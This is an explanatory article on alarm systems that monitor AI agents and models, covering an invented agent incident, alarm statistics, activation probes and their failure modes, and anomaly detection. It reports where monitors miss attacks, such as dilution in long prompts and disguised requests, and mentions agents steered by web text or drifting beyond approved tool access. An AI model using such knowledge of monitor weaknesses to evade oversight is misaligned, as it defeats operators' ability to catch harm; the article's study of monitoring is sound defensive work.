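# Danger alarms in AI systems: how internal warning signals work and how to investigate one

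## What an alarm in an AI system consists of

A danger alarm in an AI system notifies a person or an automatic control that a measurement of the running system has crossed a limit. Many of these alarms concern AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent can work overnight with nobody watching, and an alarm directs a person to the small part of that work that may have gone wrong. Much of the vocabulary comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

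### From signal to closing

In an invented example, a company runs an agent that keeps the software libraries in its code up to date. Every night the agent looks for new versions, installs them, runs the tests and writes a note of what it changed. It normally connects to two outside addresses, both public package repositories. At 02:40 one night, the engineer on duty gets an alert that the agent has connected to eleven addresses it had never contacted before. The job is still running, so she has to act before she can find out whether somebody changed the agent's assignment, text on a web page steered it off its task, or the monitoring program made a mistake.

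A signal is a measurement of a running AI system that should change when danger is present. In this case, it is the list of the agent's outgoing connections. A monitoring program turns the signal into a score, a single number for how suspicious the activity looks. Here the program compares the night's destinations with those of the past thirty nights and gives a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is the value above which the program raises an alarm, and the company had set it at 0.90. With nine new addresses, the score might have been 0.88, and no alarm would have woken the engineer.

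An agent's job has many steps, and a monitor may score each one, so the operator also needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the highest or the average. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists the score, the combining rule and the threshold as the things an operator deploys. People choose all three, and with other choices the same work by the same agent might not have set off an alarm.

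The alarm itself is the page sent to the engineer's phone, though it could equally have gone to a program that stops the job. At 02:40 the engineer has only an event and a score, which fall well short of an incident as the US standards institute NIST defines it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, even a user logging in. An incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policy. Staff declare an incident only after analysis, when their findings meet the organisation's existing criteria, and they take known false positives into account.

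The first response is what the engineer does before she knows the cause. She can pause the agent, cut the machine off from the network, or let the job run and watch it, but she should save the logs in any case. The investigation that follows is the search for the cause. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that a record of an agent opening a file captures the action, while the agent's assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to open the file. So the engineer needs the agent's instructions, the permissions it was using and the order of its steps, as well as the connection list.

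An investigation can take hours or weeks. In the survey by the vendor Abnormal AI that the article covers, just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly (of any kind, AI or not) to finishing the investigation and repair. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the records of the security operations centre at a US supercomputing facility. Staff there noticed 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

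The verdict is the investigator's conclusion about what set off the alarm and whether the danger was real. Closing is the decision to end work on the case and file it. Microsoft's Sentinel, a product for handling security alarms, requires staff to pick one of five reasons before they can close a case, including "Undetermined". A Microsoft employee, answering the question in Klongkaew (2023), *I would like an explanation on Sentinel's case closure*, advised keeping that choice for rare cases in which the investigator cannot tell what caused the incident.

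OpenAI has run a monitor of this kind over its own internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the version that used the GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave it a category and a severity level, and alerted staff to suspicious ones. The severity level serves as the score. Unlike the alarm in the invented case, these alerts arrive after the session has ended, so the person on duty cannot stop the agent's actions and can only limit their consequences.

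### Two meanings of "internal"

People speak of internal warning signals in two senses, and an engineer who gets an alarm needs to know which one applies.

In one sense, "internal" means inside the model's computation. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to detect a property from them, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. According to Gao, such signals are useful because the probe reuses computation that the model performs anyway, can produce a score before the agent completes a harmful action, and may pick up features that a small text classifier would need much more data or computing power to recover.

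In the other sense, "internal" means inside the operator's own systems. These signals come from logs, network traffic and identity records, which show which account did what and with whose permissions. Nelson and colleagues recommend constant monitoring of networks, hardware and software, the environments in which programs run, staff activity and outside service providers. They single out login attempts, changes from approved configurations and signs of tampering with the protective software itself. The alarm about the eleven addresses is of this kind. It doesn't depend on the agent being an AI model, so the same monitor would have caught an ordinary script that did the same thing.

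Agents also write out reasoning as they work, in text that a person can read. This text is part of the agent's trajectory, the full ordered record of its work on one task, which also includes its tool calls and their results. IT Brief UK describes the OpenAI monitor as analysing the models' "internal reasoning". The phrase can cause confusion because it refers to this written text and not to the models' activations, which are numbers that nobody can read without another tool.

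A connection log establishes that traffic went to an address, and the engineer can check it against a second record, such as the firewall's. The log doesn't show why the traffic was sent, and it may not identify the sender. Help Net Security points out that a security team may have the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if that agent existed for a single job or ran several layers deep inside another process. With a probe's score, the engineer knows exactly which model and step it came from, but the score is an estimate of a property, and there is no second log to check it against.

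### The four outcomes and the rates

Whatever the signal, each case the monitor handles ends in one of four ways. If there was danger, the alarm either sounded (a real alarm) or didn't (a missed danger). If there was no danger, an alarm is a false alarm and the lack of one is a correct silence. Suppose the company examines 100 of its agent's past jobs by hand and finds that 10 were dangerous.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
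|---|---|---|
| Dangerous jobs (10) | 8 real alarms | 2 missed dangers |
| Safe jobs (90) | 9 false alarms | 81 correct silences |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise one (9 of 90, or 10%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous (10 of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that are real (8 of 17, or about 47%). Precision is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate because both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals. A monitor that raises no alarm on 90% of safe jobs can still produce more false alarms than real ones, and precision falls as dangerous cases become rarer.

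Using these rates requires agreement on what counts as one case, which could be a single step, a whole job, or a job together with its retries. Gao argues for counting by the task or trajectory, because that is the level at which a false alarm burdens an operator, whereas researchers usually test a monitor on single rows of a dataset.

A further measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes the scores without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random dangerous case a higher score than a random safe one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ties count half. In Gao's notation, with S⁺ for the score of the dangerous case and S⁻ for that of the safe one,

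AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

Suppose two dangerous jobs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three safe jobs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The dangerous job scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a dangerous and a safe job (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches both dangerous jobs and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, it raises no false alarms but misses one dangerous job. AUROC is the same in both cases because it measures how well the scores sort the jobs, while the number of false alarms and missed dangers also depends on the threshold.

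The right-hand column of the table is hard to fill in. An operator can estimate precision from its closed cases, because somebody looked at each of those alarms, but nobody checks the cases that raised no alarm. To learn the detection rate, an operator needs dangerous cases it knows about from other sources, either tests it staged or attacks that came to light in some other way. Yang and colleagues had the supercomputing centre's own forensic reports. These covered eleven successful attacks in the four years for which they also had the network alarms, and the network alarms could not have revealed four of them. Eleven is a small number, and the centre had other monitors besides the network one. Still, the same network monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, so a high number of alarms doesn't show that a monitor misses few attacks.

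### Three questions behind the word "false"

By five in the morning the engineer has found the explanation. The previous afternoon, a colleague had given the agent an extra task, checking whether the web links in the company's documentation still worked, and nobody had told the night staff. The eleven addresses were the sites those links pointed to.

Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on which question one is asking: whether the detector measured correctly, whether the activity was unusual, or whether it was dangerous. The detector measured correctly, because the agent did contact eleven new addresses. The activity was unusual, because the agent had never done this before, but it was not dangerous. If the log had attributed another program's traffic to the agent, the measurement would have been wrong, and the other two questions would not apply because the activity would not have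 happened. Activity can also be dangerous without being unusual. For example, an agent that sent customer data to an address it contacts every night would not have changed this score.

Security analysts have run into the same ambiguity. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms his centre generated were false positives. When the interviewers pressed the point, it turned out that practitioners distinguished a false alarm, with no real security event behind it, from what one of them called a benign trigger, where the detector has matched exactly what it should and the activity is legitimate. Most of the 99% were benign triggers. (One analyst's story is very close to the invented case: his team chased a flood of strange network traffic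 that came from a new security tool, which colleagues had installed without telling anyone.)

Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts* makes much the same distinction. It calls an action that is real but not malicious, such as a penetration test, a "benign true positive", and uses "false positive" only for activity that did not happen.

The interviews are good evidence that the distinction exists, but they don't reliably measure its size, since the 99% figure was one person's impression. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of about 115 million network alarms as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attacks. They could connect only 0.01% with a successful attack. They warn that the figures come from one centre with an unusually open research network, and that spotting a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation. There is at least a hint of the same pattern in AI agents. AINews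 reports that OpenAI's monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, out of tens of millions of trajectories over roughly five months. It says many of these came from deliberate red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test whether safeguards such as the monitor respond, so those alerts were correct.

The question about measurement has two parts, which the closing reasons in Sentinel label "incorrect data" and "incorrect alert logic". Alahmadi and colleagues give an example of incorrect logic. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture whose name contained the words "drop table", which are also a database command. Every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into ordinary input. The data was correct, but the rule misclassified the product name as an attack. The centre still could not switch the rule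 off.

Another of the analysts' examples, alarms about outdated versions of Java, is harder to classify. The rule was right every time, but old Java was so common among the customers that finding it was not unusual. The weakness in the software was still real, and the companies had decided to accept the risk. The label "benign" therefore records a business decision and doesn't establish that there was no danger. An operator who closes an alarm about an agent's excessive permissions as "expected" is making the same kind of decision.

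In the wide sense, a false alarm is any alarm that goes off when the danger it stands for is absent, so the link-checking alarm counts as one. This definition is right for working out how much a monitor burdens the person on duty, who has to get up whether or not the danger is real. It is too broad for choosing repairs, because false alarms with different causes need different fixes. If the data was wrong, the company needs to fix the logging, and if the rule was bad, it needs to rewrite the rule. After the link-checking alarm, it can leave the detector alone, but it needs to tell the night staff when somebody changes an agent's assignment.

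The last difficulty is how to classify failed attempts. Suppose the firewall had blocked all eleven connections and nobody had asked the agent to make them. The alarm would be false if it stands for data leaving the company, but real if it stands for an agent acting outside its assignment. The operator has to write down which danger each alarm stands for before any alarm sounds, or two investigators with the same facts will enter the case in different cells of the table.

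## Signals read from inside the model

A probe learns what to flag from labelled examples, so whoever labels them decides which danger its alarm indicates. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences for someone, such as when it gives medical or investment advice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes their procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

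### Making a probe

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues first had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write a message for each, in varying tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded examples rated between 4 and 7 or rated with low confidence. In a plain summary of the work, they say they generated about 8,000 examples. Words such as "emergency" or "trivial" revealed the label in some of them, so the team trained a simple classifier that looked only at which words occurred, and removed the examples it classified most confidently.

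Next, McKenzie and colleagues recorded activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of activations. The researchers ran their examples through Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and saved the lists at layer 31 of 80. They chose that layer by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the examples and testing on the rest.

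The classifier itself is short enough to write out. For a token with activations x₁ to x_d, a linear probe computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. The second line, the logistic formula, turns the score z into a number p between 0 and 1, with z = 0 giving 0.5. Suppose a token had just three activations (2, 1 and 1.5), the weights were 0.5, −1 and 2, and b was −1. Then z = 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, and p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make a penalty as small as possible over all the examples, and leaves the language model unchanged. The penalty is −log p for an example labelled dangerous and −log(1 − p) for one labelled safe, so a p of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13 if the label is "dangerous" and 2.13 if it is "safe".

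A probe's output of p = 0.88 can be read as an 88% chance of danger only if someone has checked the probe's numbers against real frequencies. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes' outputs with GPT-4o's labels and found that the probes consistently underestimated the stakes.

### From token scores to one score

The formula gives a score for each token, but the labels apply to whole texts, so the designer needs a rule that combines ("pools") the token scores into one. Averaging them fails when the danger is in a small part of a long text.

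Take a text of 2,000 tokens with an alarm threshold of 0. The 1,980 harmless tokens score −2 each, and a dangerous passage of 20 tokens scores +6 each. The mean is

(1,980 × (−2) + 20 × 6) / 2,000 = −3,840 / 2,000 = −1.92.

The alarm does not go off. A completely harmless text would have scored −2, so the dangerous passage raised the score by only 0.08. Suppose the probe instead averages over every run of 20 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. One of these runs coincides with the passage, so the score is 6 and the alarm goes off.

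Using only the highest token score would also give 6 here, but it would give the same result for a harmless text with one alarming word. The best 20-token run around that word averages (6 − 19 × 2) / 20 = −1.6, which does not set off the alarm. The length of the run also matters, since with 200-token runs the dangerous passage's score drops back to −1.2.

A more flexible method is a weighted average, in which high-scoring tokens count for more. In a softmax probe, each token's weight is proportional to e^z. An attention probe works similarly but learns a separate formula for the weights. For the text above, softmax weighting gives about 5.7, which is nearly as good as the rolling mean. But if the same 20 tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, the tiny weights of the harmless tokens add up and pull the score down to about −1.5.

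The best pooling rule depends on the danger. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules and found that the attention, softmax and mean probes did best, while those that kept only a maximum did worse. They think this is because judging how much is at stake often requires the whole conversation. But a request for help with an attack can be a single sentence at the end of a very long prompt.

### The Gemini probes

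*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports dilution at full scale. The researchers built probes for Google DeepMind that flag prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their long harmless test prompts were mostly code from public repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long harmful prompts by adding a request for attack help to similar code.

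Nearly all the probes were trained only on short prompts, because the activations for the full set of long prompts did not fit in the chips' memory and the workaround made training about 22 times as expensive. The results below therefore mostly show how well a probe trained on short prompts works on long ones.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
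|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest token per head, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack and the attention probe missed most of them, as expected from dilution. Kramár and colleagues first replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax design has several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and adds up the highest token score from each head. This removed the dilution, but some versions fired on 44% to 82% of the long harmless prompts. The longer a text is, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million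 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

The design they selected for further work computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks, with about 1% false alarms, despite having no long prompts in its training. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The two designs they kept from this search both take something close to a maximum per head.

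The right-hand column needs some care. It is an average over nine kinds of test in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack counts 5 and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question counts 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they let a monitor score well while missing a lot. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks, 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and 42.46% of attacks disguised specifically to test the monitors. It also raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would be 7,000 alarms per million. (Kramár and colleagues write in one place that a variant of this probe beat every language model they tested. Their own results have Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%, both ahead of the variant's 2.50%.)

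The main advantage of the probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. The two can also be combined by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system does nothing if the score is below the lower threshold, raises the alarm if it is above the upper one, and passes the prompt to the language model if it is in between. When the selected probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either had alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared. Google has since used these findings in probes that run on the public versions of Gemini.

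### Alarms set off by a word

The best high-stakes probe designs sorted conversations with a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six test sets, which included medical transcripts and requests involving software tools and differed considerably from the training examples. Monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed about as well, but the probes needed about a million times less computation, provided that the model was already producing the activations while answering.

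The results were much weaker at a threshold strict enough to hold the false-alarm rate at 1%. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone to take action on users, and they recommend the probe as a first filter whose alarms lead to a closer look. They also report that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97.

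The team also wrote difficult cases by hand, and one of them produced a false alarm. In it, someone asks whether it was very wrong to go out through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe classed the question as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes when the team deleted the word "emergency". The word had this effect even though the team had filtered the training examples for such words. A phrase like "minor wound" sometimes had the opposite effect, lowering the score in a situation that was serious.

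The problem is worse in technical fields, where experts and attackers use the same vocabulary. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026), He, Sel and colleagues studied it in probes for biological and chemical weapons. They had a language model work 64 sensitive biological terms into plainly innocent requests, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. A second model rated how suspicious each request looked, and they kept only the 448 with the lowest rating. Every probe did worse on these requests than on the ordinary biology tests, and so did a language model they had trained as a classifier, so the weakness isn't peculiar to probes.

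Two of the false alarms came from a science-fiction novelist who wanted believable names for invented diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola" and "brucillex syndrome". Most of the probes also fired when players asked how to get further in a video game about spreading a virus.

He and colleagues point out that earlier developers had already trained on plenty of harmless technical text and still got these alarms, so adding more may not be enough. They attribute the alarms partly to pooling rules that let a few tokens decide the result. Their own probe averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores, so that one high window is no longer enough to trigger an alarm. During training, they also penalise the probe when its window scores jump up and down on harmless text.

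He and colleagues report that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, their method improves the detection rate by about 36% over strong earlier probes. On the 448 innocent requests, the gain over the most similar earlier design was only 1.5 to 2.7 points of AUROC for two of the models. One reason may be that neighbouring windows overlap, so all eight can contain the same word. He and colleagues acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms remain difficult.

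### What it means when a probe fires

When a probe fires, the activations for the text resemble those of the examples labelled dangerous closely enough to pass the threshold. The resemblance may come from the danger itself or from a word or topic that the dangerous examples happened to share. The resemblance doesn't show that the model intends anything. Even a good answer to a medical question should set off the high-stakes probe, because that probe doesn't measure the model's conduct.

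GPT-4o labelled both the training and test examples for the high-stakes probe, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. These figures are reassuring about the labels, but they also show that people don't always agree on what counts as high stakes.

An operator will also want to know whether the probe detects anything that the model's output doesn't already show. Most chat models refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal serves as an alarm without any extra monitoring. The hope is that reading activations can also catch requests that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway.

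Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026). They gave fifteen open models 2,248 requests worded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. The median refusal rate was 32% for harmful requests and 4.5% for harmless ones (about 24 of 536). For each model, the researchers then set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. This prevented a monitor from catching more harmful requests just by flagging more requests overall.

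The activations were read at two points, one of which was the end of the user's request. There, Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples, caught 23% of the harmful requests, and a linear probe caught 31%. A text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe caught 33%. It was given only the text, converted into numbers by a small separate model. At this point, the probe did about as well as the text classifier and the refusal, while Latent Guard did worse.

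Just before the first word of the reply, Latent Guard caught 44%. (The median gain over the refusal within a model was 7.4 percentage points, which is less than 44 minus 32 because each figure is a separate median over the fifteen models.) But the reply is largely determined by this point, and the score might only reflect that. To test this, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. If the monitors on both models only measured how harmful a request looks, they would rank these requests alike. Since the two models responded in opposite ways, one monitor would then match its own model's refusals as much as the other mismatched. Their statistic is the sum of two AUROCs minus 1, where each AUROC measures how well a monitor's score predicts its own model's refusals. It is 0 when the monitors rank the requests alike, as with AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3. AUROCs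 of 0.7 and 0.7 give 0.4, which means that each monitor follows its own model.

On the reworded requests, Latent Guard scored 0.42 when read just before the reply, close to the 0.44 to 0.48 scored by monitors designed to detect an upcoming refusal. All the monitors that read the end of the request scored between 0.05 and 0.15. Of the 38 combinations of monitor, training set and reading point, only those that followed the model's own decision clearly beat the refusal.

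Even that gain is partly an artefact of counting refusals by looking for set phrases. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers found only 13 that gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals that used different wording.

There was an exception when Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only the harmless requests that were everyday instructions with one or two violent-sounding words put in. Probes with 2,000 training examples per class then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusal did, while the text classifier gained only about 3 points. But at that threshold, the linear probe reading the end of the request also flagged 59% of another group of harmless requests. The models had refused 4% of that group. The study covers single requests to models with up to 32 billion parameters,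 so it doesn't show how such monitors compare on an agent's long trajectory.

Gao gives a more general reason not to expect hidden knowledge from activations. Call everything that goes into the model O, the activations A and the danger to be predicted Y. For a fixed model, the activations follow from the input by a fixed calculation, A = f(O). Two cases with identical inputs then have identical activations, so the activations can't tell a dangerous case from a safe one unless the inputs already differ. In the notation of information theory,

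I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that somebody who has O learns nothing more about Y from A. Any rule h that raises an alarm from the activations is also a rule on the input, namely h(f(O)).

Gao calls this an information ceiling (his Proposition 2), and it holds under two conditions. First, O must include everything the model used. If a reviewer sees only the agent's last message, but the model also read a web page and a confidential set of instructions, the activations may well contain information the reviewer lacks. Second, the reader of O must be able to apply any rule, however complicated, even one that amounts to running the model itself, which real text classifiers are far from able to do.

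That second condition leaves many uses for probes. The strongest argument for them is that they use ten thousand to a million times less computation than a language-model monitor. A probe can also finish before the reply has begun. The evidence that probes are easier to train is more mixed. In tests by He and colleagues, a probe with 262,000 learned numbers matched a trained language-model classifier with about 90 million on biology, beat it on chemistry and lost to it on general high-stakes conversations. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, probes with 500 examples per class ranked requests slightly worse than text classifiers did (0.77 against 0.80 AUROC). With 2,000, a linear probe was clearly better on harmful requests presented with a persuasive justification, by 0.11 AUROC. Activation monitors also substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of Gao's four settings.

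### Named internal features

A probe can only flag a danger that somebody thought of in advance and collected examples for, which McKenzie and colleagues name as a source of blind spots. Some interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their answers, instead start by looking for recurring patterns in the activations, called features, and then work out what each one stands for. Once they have named a feature, its strength at each token can serve as a signal, but they also need evidence that the name is accurate.

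Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented one way of finding and naming features in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, it picks out the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize", by measuring the effect of each activation on later outputs and averaging it over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each output would shift if an activation rose slightly.)

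A label from the J-lens describes what a pattern does on average, but an alarm always concerns one particular case. Suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the score of the word "password" by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.0 in four contexts. The average is 0.6, and if no other word has a higher one, "password" is a sensible name for the pattern, even though the pattern had no effect on that word in the fourth context. The method also finds only what the model can put into words. Bownds describes the bulk of the processing as lying outside this set, and the J-lens would not name a danger that showed up only there. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method themselves.

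The research on emotion concepts comes closer to a danger alarm. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that these "emotion vectors" become active when a text depicts a character showing the corresponding emotion. They also track Claude's reaction as a user describes an increasingly dangerous situation, and a vector labelled "loving" becomes active before and during a sympathetic reply to someone who is sad. In addition to observing these correlations, the researchers used steering, which means artificially strengthening a vector to see whether the model's behaviour changes. According to Stanford's Luo Lab, the experiments suggest that "a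 kind of psychiatric monitoring" could be useful for language models.

A fear vector that rises with danger is an attractive candidate for an alarm, but Anthropic's summary also gives a reason for caution. If the vector becomes active both when the model reacts to a dangerous situation and when it reads about a frightened character, a high value doesn't identify whose fear it is. A novelist's draft could set off the alarm, just as the invented disease names did. The measurement also doesn't establish whether the model feels anything, but an operator can use the signal without knowing that.

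McKenzie and colleagues considered using sparse autoencoders, which sort activations into features without labelled examples, for monitoring, but decided against them because other researchers had reported reliability problems. Gao's ceiling applies to features as much as to probes, since a model computes both from the same input. To use a feature as an alarm, an operator would, as with a probe, have to choose a pooling rule and a threshold and count the false alarms on harmless text from the monitored system. A feature's name helps an engineer investigate an alarm. If the log shows that a feature called "password" rose sharply at a certain token, she knows which part of the trajectory to read first and can check it for a password.

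## Signals from unusual behaviour and system records

Anomaly detection lets a monitor work without any examples of danger. Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer (2010), in *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual procedure, in which a monitor builds a profile of normal behaviour during a training period and then raises an alert when later behaviour doesn't match it, often using a simple measure of distance. Unlike a list of known attacks, this method can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. It also tends to produce many false alarms, because people change how they use a system.

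### Measuring distance from normal

The alarm about the eleven addresses came from a monitor that tracked only the agent's network destinations. Operators usually record several measurements, which tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose the company's agent made an average of 4 connections per task over several hundred ordinary tasks, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2. It also read an average of 30 files per task, with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the two counts is 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so tasks with many connections usually involve many files.

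Two tasks now come in. One made 8 connections and read 30 files, and the other made 8 connections and read 50 files. The second looks more extreme, since both of its numbers are two standard deviations above average, while the first has a perfectly average number of files. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes the correlation into account and gives the opposite answer. Write z₁ for the number of standard deviations by which the connections differ from their mean, z₂ for the same figure for files, and ρ for the correlation. The squared distance is

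D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For the task with 30 files, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so

D² = (4 − 0 + 0) / (1 − 0.64) = 4 / 0.36 ≈ 11.1.

For the task with 50 files, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2, so

D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4.

Judging by its past behaviour, the agent should read about 46 files in a task with 8 connections. Fifty is close to that, but 30 is far below it. In the task with 30 files, the agent made more connections than its work on the files would explain, and a monitor that checked each number separately would have missed this.

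If both measurements followed a bell curve, a share e^(−D²/2) of normal tasks would lie at a distance of D or more. That is about 1 in 260 for the task with 30 files and 1 in 9 for the one with 50. Connection counts can't fall below zero and often include a few very large values, so an operator should count how many past safe tasks exceeded a given distance instead of relying on the formula.

With more than two measurements, the formula becomes

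D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of measurements for the new case, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. The table grows quickly. Fifty measurements have 1,225 different pairs, and a few weeks of logs may be too little to estimate them all.

The distance also doesn't show in which direction a task is unusual. A task with no connections and 30 files gets the same 11.1 as the one with 8 connections, although the most likely explanation for the missing connections is that the network was down.

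Updating the profile reduces the false alarms caused by changing habits, but it can also hide gradual drift. Suppose the agent makes one more connection per task every ten nights, and the monitor recalculates its average from the past thirty nights. After 100 nights the agent makes 14 connections per task, five standard deviations above the original average. By then the monitor's average has risen to about 12.5, so the new figure looks ordinary. Chetan Arora of Monash University described this kind of drift to The Indian Express, in which an agent gets access to more and more tools and ends up doing far more than anyone approved, though nothing dramatic happens at any single moment. An operator can guard against this by also keeping a fixed profile from a period that somebody has reviewed.

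### Whether anyone knows what is normal

Many security teams don't have such a profile for their agents. In a survey reported by IT Brew in November 2026, 43.6% of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. The survey came from Abnormal AI, which has an interest in the result because it sells security software based on detecting unusual behaviour.

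Help Net Security's account of the same survey words the finding more strongly. It reports that nearly half of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective. Having difficulty with a task is less serious than failing at it completely, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact percentage. Respondents were divided even though 87% said their organisations had mostly or fully put behavioural baselining into operation. This may be partly because about three quarters kept baselines for people's sign-ins, but only about half did so for AI agents.

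Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. She also thinks current detection tools are better suited to people than to agents. A person in a job has a history of months or years, but an agent may have none. One security chief in the survey gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. For agents like that, an operator can build the profile from all past tasks of the same type. This helps only if the operator knows which type of task the agent had, and a vague request such as a clerk's "sort out the invoices" could cover many types.

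### Danger theory

Even with a perfect profile of normal behaviour, an operator could not tell from it which departures are harmful. Immunologists have debated a similar problem. For decades, the dominant theory was that the immune system distinguishes the body's own material ("self") from foreign material ("non-self") and attacks what is foreign. Matzinger (1994), in *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family*, proposed instead that its main purpose is to detect danger and protect against it, and that it may not respond to the difference between self and non-self at all.

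The immune system normally leaves food and harmless gut bacteria alone, although they are foreign, but it sometimes reacts to the body's own cells when they are under stress. According to danger theory, injured cells trigger the response by releasing alarm signals. When a cell dies of injury, it bursts and spills its contents, which activates the immune system. Cells that die in the orderly way the body uses to replace old ones don't spill their contents, and may calm the response.

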